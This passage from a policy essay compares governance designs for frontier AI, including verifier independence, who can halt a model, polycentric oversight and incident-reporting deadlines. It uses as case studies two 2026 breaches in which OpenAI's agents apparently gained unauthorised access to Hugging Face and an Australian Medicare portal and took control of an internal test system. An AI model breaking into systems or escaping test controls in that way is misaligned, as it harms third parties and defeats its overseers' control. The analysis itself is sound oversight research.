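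The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, lists AI specialists' competitive incentives as one of the bill's advantages. Competition could encourage the specialists to invent better tests, but the credit rating studies suggest that it could also encourage them to please developers. The bill relies on the Under Secretary to prevent that.

Congress could change this without abandoning private verifiers. The Under Secretary could assign IVOs to developers, and the developers could pay into a common fund. A company needs an IVO only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. A levy of half a percent on that spending would raise almost $17 million a year from a company at the threshold. The government could also announce what share of assessments it will repeat but keep secret which ones.

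Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and also mention an industry levy and fees from businesses that use AI in risky settings. But they find little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and they call for more research rather than recommending one. Their co-authors include Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary licensing scheme, and Weil, although not every co-author endorses every claim.

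Interim proposals include requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and imposing a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditors. Standard contracts would also make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. These measures seem worth adopting, but a developer could still drop an auditor it dislikes.

Evaluators would also still depend on developers for access, even if someone else paid them. An evaluator whose staff, donations and scientific standing all depend on seeing the newest models has something comparable to the $15 million at stake, even if it takes no fee. A legal right of access would help only if the developer couldn't choose which evaluator received it.

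### Too few verifiers to assign at random

The main practical objection to random assignment is that there may be too few assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, probably only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Both also specialise. Apollo mainly studies deceptive models, so randomly assigning it to judge a developer's defences against biological weapons would waste its skills, and it might miss the danger.

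Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Their work was also fairly standard, whereas a frontier verifier may need months to understand a developer's systems, which would make frequent reassignment expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex work such as financial auditing.

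Europe's experience after the PIP scandal supports the objection. The EU made certifiers meet stricter standards, and too few qualified in time to handle all the devices that needed new certificates. In 2023 it postponed the deadlines by several years to keep useful products on the market. If the US government had licensed only two IVOs, it would face similar pressure to tolerate weak work from them.

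But scarcity also gives verifiers some protection. If developers must have a verifier and every good one has a waiting list, a verifier that loses a client can soon find another. In the example, a verifier that could replace its client within a year would lose $5 million instead of $15 million, and leniency would be profitable only if the chance of being caught were below 8.3%. This works only if other developers will hire a verifier known to be strict.

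An agency could list the qualified teams for each type of risk, remove those with a conflict of interest, and assign each developer one of the rest at random for two or three years. Even with only two qualified teams, this would stop the developer from choosing its own verifier, which matters more than having a large pool. It would also stop the agency from sending its harshest team to a company that the president disliked.

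Where only one team is qualified, government can still repeat part of its work. If five developers each had two reports a year, checking one in three would mean three or four repeat assessments annually. A public body the size of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, could probably manage this. The American centre would need more money first. Re-checks could therefore begin before there were enough private verifiers to assign them at random, as long as the public testers had a legal right to see what the verifier had seen.

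## Does dividing authority limit power, and can it act in time?

An honest verifier limits a developer's power only if someone with authority acts on its reports, and that person needs a check too. The table lists who would hold each of the seven powers under the six designs and, in brackets, who could overrule or remove the holder. It uses one version of each design: Hadfield and Clark's market, Hassabis's industry body, the FRONTIER Act, Weil's insurance scheme, Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, and the arrangements now in place at OpenAI and Anthropic.

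| Power | Regulatory market | Industry body | Public authority | Insurance | Joint project | Internal checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Government (voters) | Industry body (supervising agency) | Congress, with much left to the Commerce Department (voters) | Insurers, through price (legislature) | Founding governments (their voters) | Executives (board) |
| Writing rules | Private regulators (licensing agency) | Industry body (supervising agency) | Commerce Department (Congress, courts) | Insurers (rival insurers) | Project board (founding governments) | Executives (board) |
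| Inspecting | Private regulators (licensing agency) | Industry body (supervising agency) | IVOs (Commerce Department) and auditors (nobody) | Insurers (rival insurers) | Project staff (project board) | Invited evaluators (executives) |
| Approving release | Private regulators, if their rules require it (licensing agency) | Industry body (supervising agency) | Executives (Commerce Department, in an emergency) | Insurers, by refusing cover (rival insurers) | Two-thirds of the votes (nobody) | Executives (board) |
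| Stopping a model | Government, through a register (courts) | Not specified | Secretary of Commerce (courts, after a final order) | The state, if a developer has no cover (courts) | Founding governments, through shutdown switches (nobody) | Executives (board) |
| Punishing | Private regulators and government (courts) | Industry body, if it follows FINRA (agency, then courts) | Courts (higher courts) | Courts, through damages (higher courts) | Project board, by replacing its contractor (founding governments) | Board, by dismissing executives (whoever elects the board) |
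| Owning or directing the model | Executives (board) | Executives (board) | Executives (board) | Executives (board) | Project board (founding governments) | Executives (board) |

### Where power only moves

Executives keep control of the model under every design except the joint project. The other five designs can limit what executives do with it only if an outsider sees how the company uses its models internally. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs and the evaluators now inside Anthropic have some chance of seeing this, but a body that tests models just before release doesn't.

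The joint project takes the model away from executives but puts all seven powers under one board, where the United States can win any ordinary vote alone. The industry body would hold five of the seven powers, and a single agency could overrule it on all five. If the agency became too friendly with the developers, no other body in that column could correct it.

The FRONTIER Act gives different jobs to the Secretary of Commerce and the Under Secretary for AI Security, but the President would appoint and could dismiss both, so authority is less divided than it looks. A developer that wanted the department to ignore a dangerous model would need only the President's support. State attorneys general could still sue over violations, but they couldn't stop the model.

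In Weil's insurance scheme, the main check on an unreasonable insurer is that the developer can go to another one. Trout's preferred version has a single insurer, which removes that check.

The regulatory market divides the powers most widely, because elected governments set the goals while several private regulators write the rules and inspect. But their customers are frontier developers, and there may be too few of those to support several regulators.

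The designs can also be combined. Congress could require insurance as well as IVOs, and companies could keep their embedded evaluators. A developer would then face several bodies that don't owe their positions to the same person. Supporters have evidence from much older fields.

### The case for many centres

Under polycentric governance, several bodies make decisions independently of one another within a shared set of rules. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues applied the idea to American cities in 1961. Elinor Ostrom, his wife and collaborator, spent much of her career testing it and shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009.

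Some of Ostrom's early research was on police departments. Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge small suburban forces into large city ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods around Indianapolis and then studied dozens of other metropolitan areas. Small departments patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories and radio dispatch worked better on a larger scale. She concluded that different tasks need organisations of different sizes, so no single size is best for a police force.

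In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed for generations, some for centuries, without private ownership or central government control. Many similar attempts had failed. In the ones that lasted, users helped make the rules and monitored one another, and a first offence brought only a small penalty. Larger systems were managed at several levels. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and a court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them.

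Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* applies her findings to AI. It opposes one form of decentralization, in which affected communities would take authority from companies and regulators and run small AI models of their own. It argues that nobody can say who belongs to such a community, that activists with time for meetings would dominate it, and that someone would still have to pay for the computers and settle disputes over data. It favors overlapping professional bodies instead. For example, a medical board could refuse to certify clinics that use an unsafe model, a malpractice insurer could charge them more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could buy a different one. The developer would have to satisfy all of them, which is harder than capturing one regulator.

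This is a good argument about how hospitals or schools should use AI, but it is weaker for frontier models. The essay concedes that no number of such bodies can undo the concentration of power among the companies that build these models, and that protecting model weights from theft and limiting dangerous abilities need coordination by one or more states.

Ostrom's fishers also had a reason for restraint that AI developers mostly lack, because a fisher who helped empty the lake would go hungry along with the neighbours. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on a company that had no say in the test. Professional bodies also have their own interests. One reader of the Cosmos essay commented that taxi drivers asked to judge driverless cars might call them unsafe to keep their jobs.

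Ostrom argued in her later work on climate change that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty, because they would learn from one another and their own voters could judge the results. By the same reasoning, California and New York were right to pass frontier-safety laws before Congress did.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues try to combine central and local authority in a system of checks among the public, the state, companies and AI systems. Central bodies could demand evidence, and the state would own some AI infrastructure so that it didn't depend entirely on companies. Communities could refuse to let an AI system operate in their area, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. If AI suddenly became more dangerous, central bodies could take over some functions and hand them back later.

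They recognise that temporary powers often become permanent, so they would attach expiry dates and independent review. They also warn of a system in which "committees proliferate but decisions stall", so they want small central bodies with high authority. But such bodies raise the same fear that people have about a single regulator. Their design is conceptual, and a legislature adopting it would still have to decide who could dismiss the head of each central body.

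### Who answers for a failure?

Dividing authority can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. After the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, the public inquiry found that the architect and the contractors who chose the building's flammable cladding had each assumed that someone else was responsible for checking its safety. Manufacturers, private certifiers and the local council's inspectors all had some part in approving the materials or the work.

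In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black argues that a body in a system of divided authority has to satisfy several audiences that want incompatible things, so gaining one audience's trust may mean losing another's. METR faces this problem at Anthropic, where it accepts some redactions because it needs the company's trust to keep its access. Outsiders may then doubt its reports. Adding another supervisor wouldn't solve this, since METR would have one more audience to satisfy.

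Officials may also divide authority to avoid blame. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, describes in *The Blame Game* (2011) how politicians delegate unpopular or risky decisions so that someone else takes the criticism. A president could claim credit for a booming AI industry and, after a disaster, blame the private verifier that had approved the model. The verifier would blame the developer for hiding information, and the developer would point to the verifier's favourable report.

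A written record helps against this, and the FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a good reason to keep one, since a documented warning could save their licence. Investigators could then see who had ignored the advice. But the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce leave a warning unanswered without giving reasons. Requiring a written answer within a few days would show who had decided to let the model run.

### Choosing the mildest overseer

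Banks in the United States have long had some choice of supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being gentler. The office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its income. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

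*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) gives better evidence of how supervisors usually behave than a single scandal does. Many banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining the bank on a fixed schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Because the bank can't choose which supervisor comes next, the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank.

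Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed some of these downgrades at the next visit. In states where federal and state ratings differed more, more banks failed and fewer repaid the emergency government aid they had received in the financial crisis. The most likely explanation for the difference in ratings was that state supervisors worried more about the local economy, and some also had fewer staff and less money. The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

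The study measures disagreement between supervisors more directly than competition between them, because the schedule was fixed. But it shows what a bank could gain by having only the milder supervisor. It also shows some benefit from having two, since federal examiners found problems that state examiners had tolerated.

The states have so far been stricter than the federal government on frontier AI, so the study doesn't prove that national regulators are tougher in general. Its more useful lesson is that local economic interests may make a regulator more lenient. California collects a lot of tax from AI companies and their employees, so it might hesitate to stop a model that supports them. Australia has no leading frontier developer, so it has less to lose by being strict.

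Having several overseers makes a company more careful mainly when it must satisfy all of them rather than choose one. Volkswagen's diesel cars faced both systems. In the EU, a carmaker could ask any member country's authority to approve a new model for the whole EU. In the United States, Volkswagen had to satisfy both the federal Environmental Protection Agency and California's Air Resources Board. After university researchers measured suspiciously high emissions from the cars on American roads, both agencies investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat the tests. Millions of cars with the same software were on European roads with valid approvals.

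An AI developer that can pick its IVO or insurer is closer to Volkswagen's position in Europe than to its position in the United States. Requiring the developer to satisfy two overseers it didn't choose would bring it closer to the American position. But the two would duplicate work, and the stricter one would in effect set the standard for everyone, which is what developers dislike about separate state laws.

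### Two breaches in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI let us check how quickly each design might have worked. One is the attack on Hugging Face, and most of its dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The other is the break-in at a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its dates come mainly from emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges in order.

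| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents gain unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
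| First published result of an outside review | 26 August | 10 November, recommendations only |

Neither incident was a catastrophe. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. So the two cases are evidence of how fast people noticed and reported a breach, but not of how they would handle something much worse.

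Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face at once. By 23 July OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down too.

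Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal system during a test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff took the system offline after finding that agents had taken control of it, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

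OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end a test when a model misbehaves. This suggests that the power to stop a model can be unclear even inside one company. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside review. METR and Redwood published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June fell outside that period.

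The response in the Medicare case was much slower. OpenAI found the breach during a review of old test and training records, no more than 54 days after it happened, and then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff read the message almost 36 hours later. After nine days the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its cybersecurity coordinator. The documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

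Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better.

Public agencies can be slow too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the agency that runs the Medicare website. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the agency reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, but it had already known about 117 of them for at least 50 days. A law that puts a public agency in charge therefore needs deadlines for the agency as well as the developer.

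### Who would have known, and who could have stopped it?

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An internal model without the usual safeguards also broke into the Medicare site. Powers over released products would therefore have helped little in either case.

| Design | Who would have to be told, and by when | Who could stop an internal model |
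|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The developer's private regulator, by a deadline in its own rules | The private regulator, if its rules allowed this |
| Industry body | The industry body; no deadline proposed yet | Nobody outside the company, unless a law added the power |
| Public authority (FRONTIER Act) | The federal government, within 72 hours of a critical safety incident | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe were imminent |
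| Insurance | The insurer, by a deadline in the policy | Nobody quickly, though the insurer could refuse to renew |
| Joint project | The project's board, including Australia; no deadline proposed | The founding governments, through shutdown switches |
| Internal checks | The board and embedded evaluators, when staff tell them or they notice | The company's executives or board |

Hadfield's register of frontier models wouldn't have helped, because it works through a model's customers and the research prototype had none. Hassabis's plan has the same gap, because a developer would need a pass only to enter the market. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the Secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to do using the Medicare breach as evidence.

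If the Act had been in force and had counted both breaches as critical safety incidents, its 72-hour deadline for Hugging Face would have expired on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role. The deadline for Medicare would have been 15 August at the latest, so the American government would have known about that breach at least 26 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. The Australian government might still have had to wait for the American government to pass the news on, a delay that a duty to tell the victim as well would solve.

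A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach can't make the company discover it sooner. In the Medicare case, at least a month passed before OpenAI noticed anything. A report could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if the reporting duty had covered the alert of 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would then have ended on 30 June, with 11 days left to act. Covering such alerts means requiring companies to report near misses, such as a model getting around the controls on a test without harming anyone outside.

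The laws in force don't go that far. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and most of its definition of such an incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear how far this deadline applies to an internal model that nobody in Europe could use.

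Reporting every near miss would produce many false alarms, which could overwhelm a small agency. Developers might also stop looking for problems if each discovery brought an investigation. Australia seems to have considered this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on a news aggregator, says that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. It also says that the reporting deadline was still undecided in November, and that the Medicare break-in did not violate any existing Australian law.

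The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into OpenAI's Medicare breach and plans a dedicated AI regulator with significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the recommendation on incident reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" making it mandatory.

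Any of the designs could be improved by having the developer send each incident report simultaneously to everyone with a role, including its verifier, its insurer, the public authority and the victim. No single recipient could then bury the report or delay the others by leaving it unread. This doesn't change who makes each decision, although each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak.

### Stopping alone or together

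If several bodies may stop a model, a law has to say whether each can do so alone or whether they must agree. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. Three bodies each recognise 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must want to stop the model | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped by mistake | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Safe models stopped, out of 990 |
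|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body acting as sole regulator | 80% | 5% | 2 | 50 |
| Any one of the three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 0.1 | 141 |
| Any two of the three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 1 | 7 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 5 | 0.1 |

Requiring all three bodies to agree stops fewer dangerous models than having a single regulator, because one body that has doubts can keep a model running. Letting any one body act alone stops almost every dangerous model but also halts about one safe model in seven. Requiring two of the three to agree stops more dangerous models and halts fewer safe ones than a single regulator does.

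Whether halting a model should require one body or two depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Letting any one body act catches about one more dangerous model than requiring two, but halts about 134 more safe ones. Letting one body act is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model costs more than about 140 times as much as halting a safe one. If mistakenly halting a model for a week costs its developer $50 million, the harm from a missed model would have to exceed $7 billion. If the halt lasted one day and cost a seventh as much, the harm would have to exceed $1 billion.

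This suggests letting any one of several bodies halt a model for a few days, but requiring the agreement of a second body or a court for a longer halt. A short halt does less damage if an official misuses it to punish a critic or help a rival. Each body could use the power only once on the same facts, to prevent a series of short halts from becoming a ban.

The example assumes that the three bodies make independent mistakes. If they all rely on what the developer tells them, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and three bodies may be little better than one. Nobody outside OpenAI could have acted on the 27 June alert without hearing of it. Having several bodies with the power to order a stop is useful only if at least some of them have their own access to the company's records.

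Requiring several bodies to agree also has different effects before and after a model's release. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that the status quo is harder to change when more people must agree to the change. Before release, the status quo is that the public can't use the model, so requiring several approvals favours caution. Once the model is in use, requiring several bodies to agree on a stop protects the developer. To favour caution at both stages, a law would need to require many approvals for release and few for a temporary halt. Requiring many approvals for release would also give more bodies a way to keep newcomers out, which is why critics worry about a safety cartel.

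The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the advantage of letting several authorities act independently. Its second crash was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the EU followed on 12 March. The American regulator, which had certified the design, said that evening that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March. If the other authorities had needed its consent, the aircraft would have kept flying longer in their countries.

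Each aviation authority could clear its own airspace, which protected the people below. A national AI regulator can't offer the same protection, because a model running in a data centre abroad can attack the country's computers. If Australia had banned OpenAI's products at home in June, the agent that entered the Medicare portal would still have been running. Only OpenAI or a government with authority over OpenAI's computers could have stopped it.
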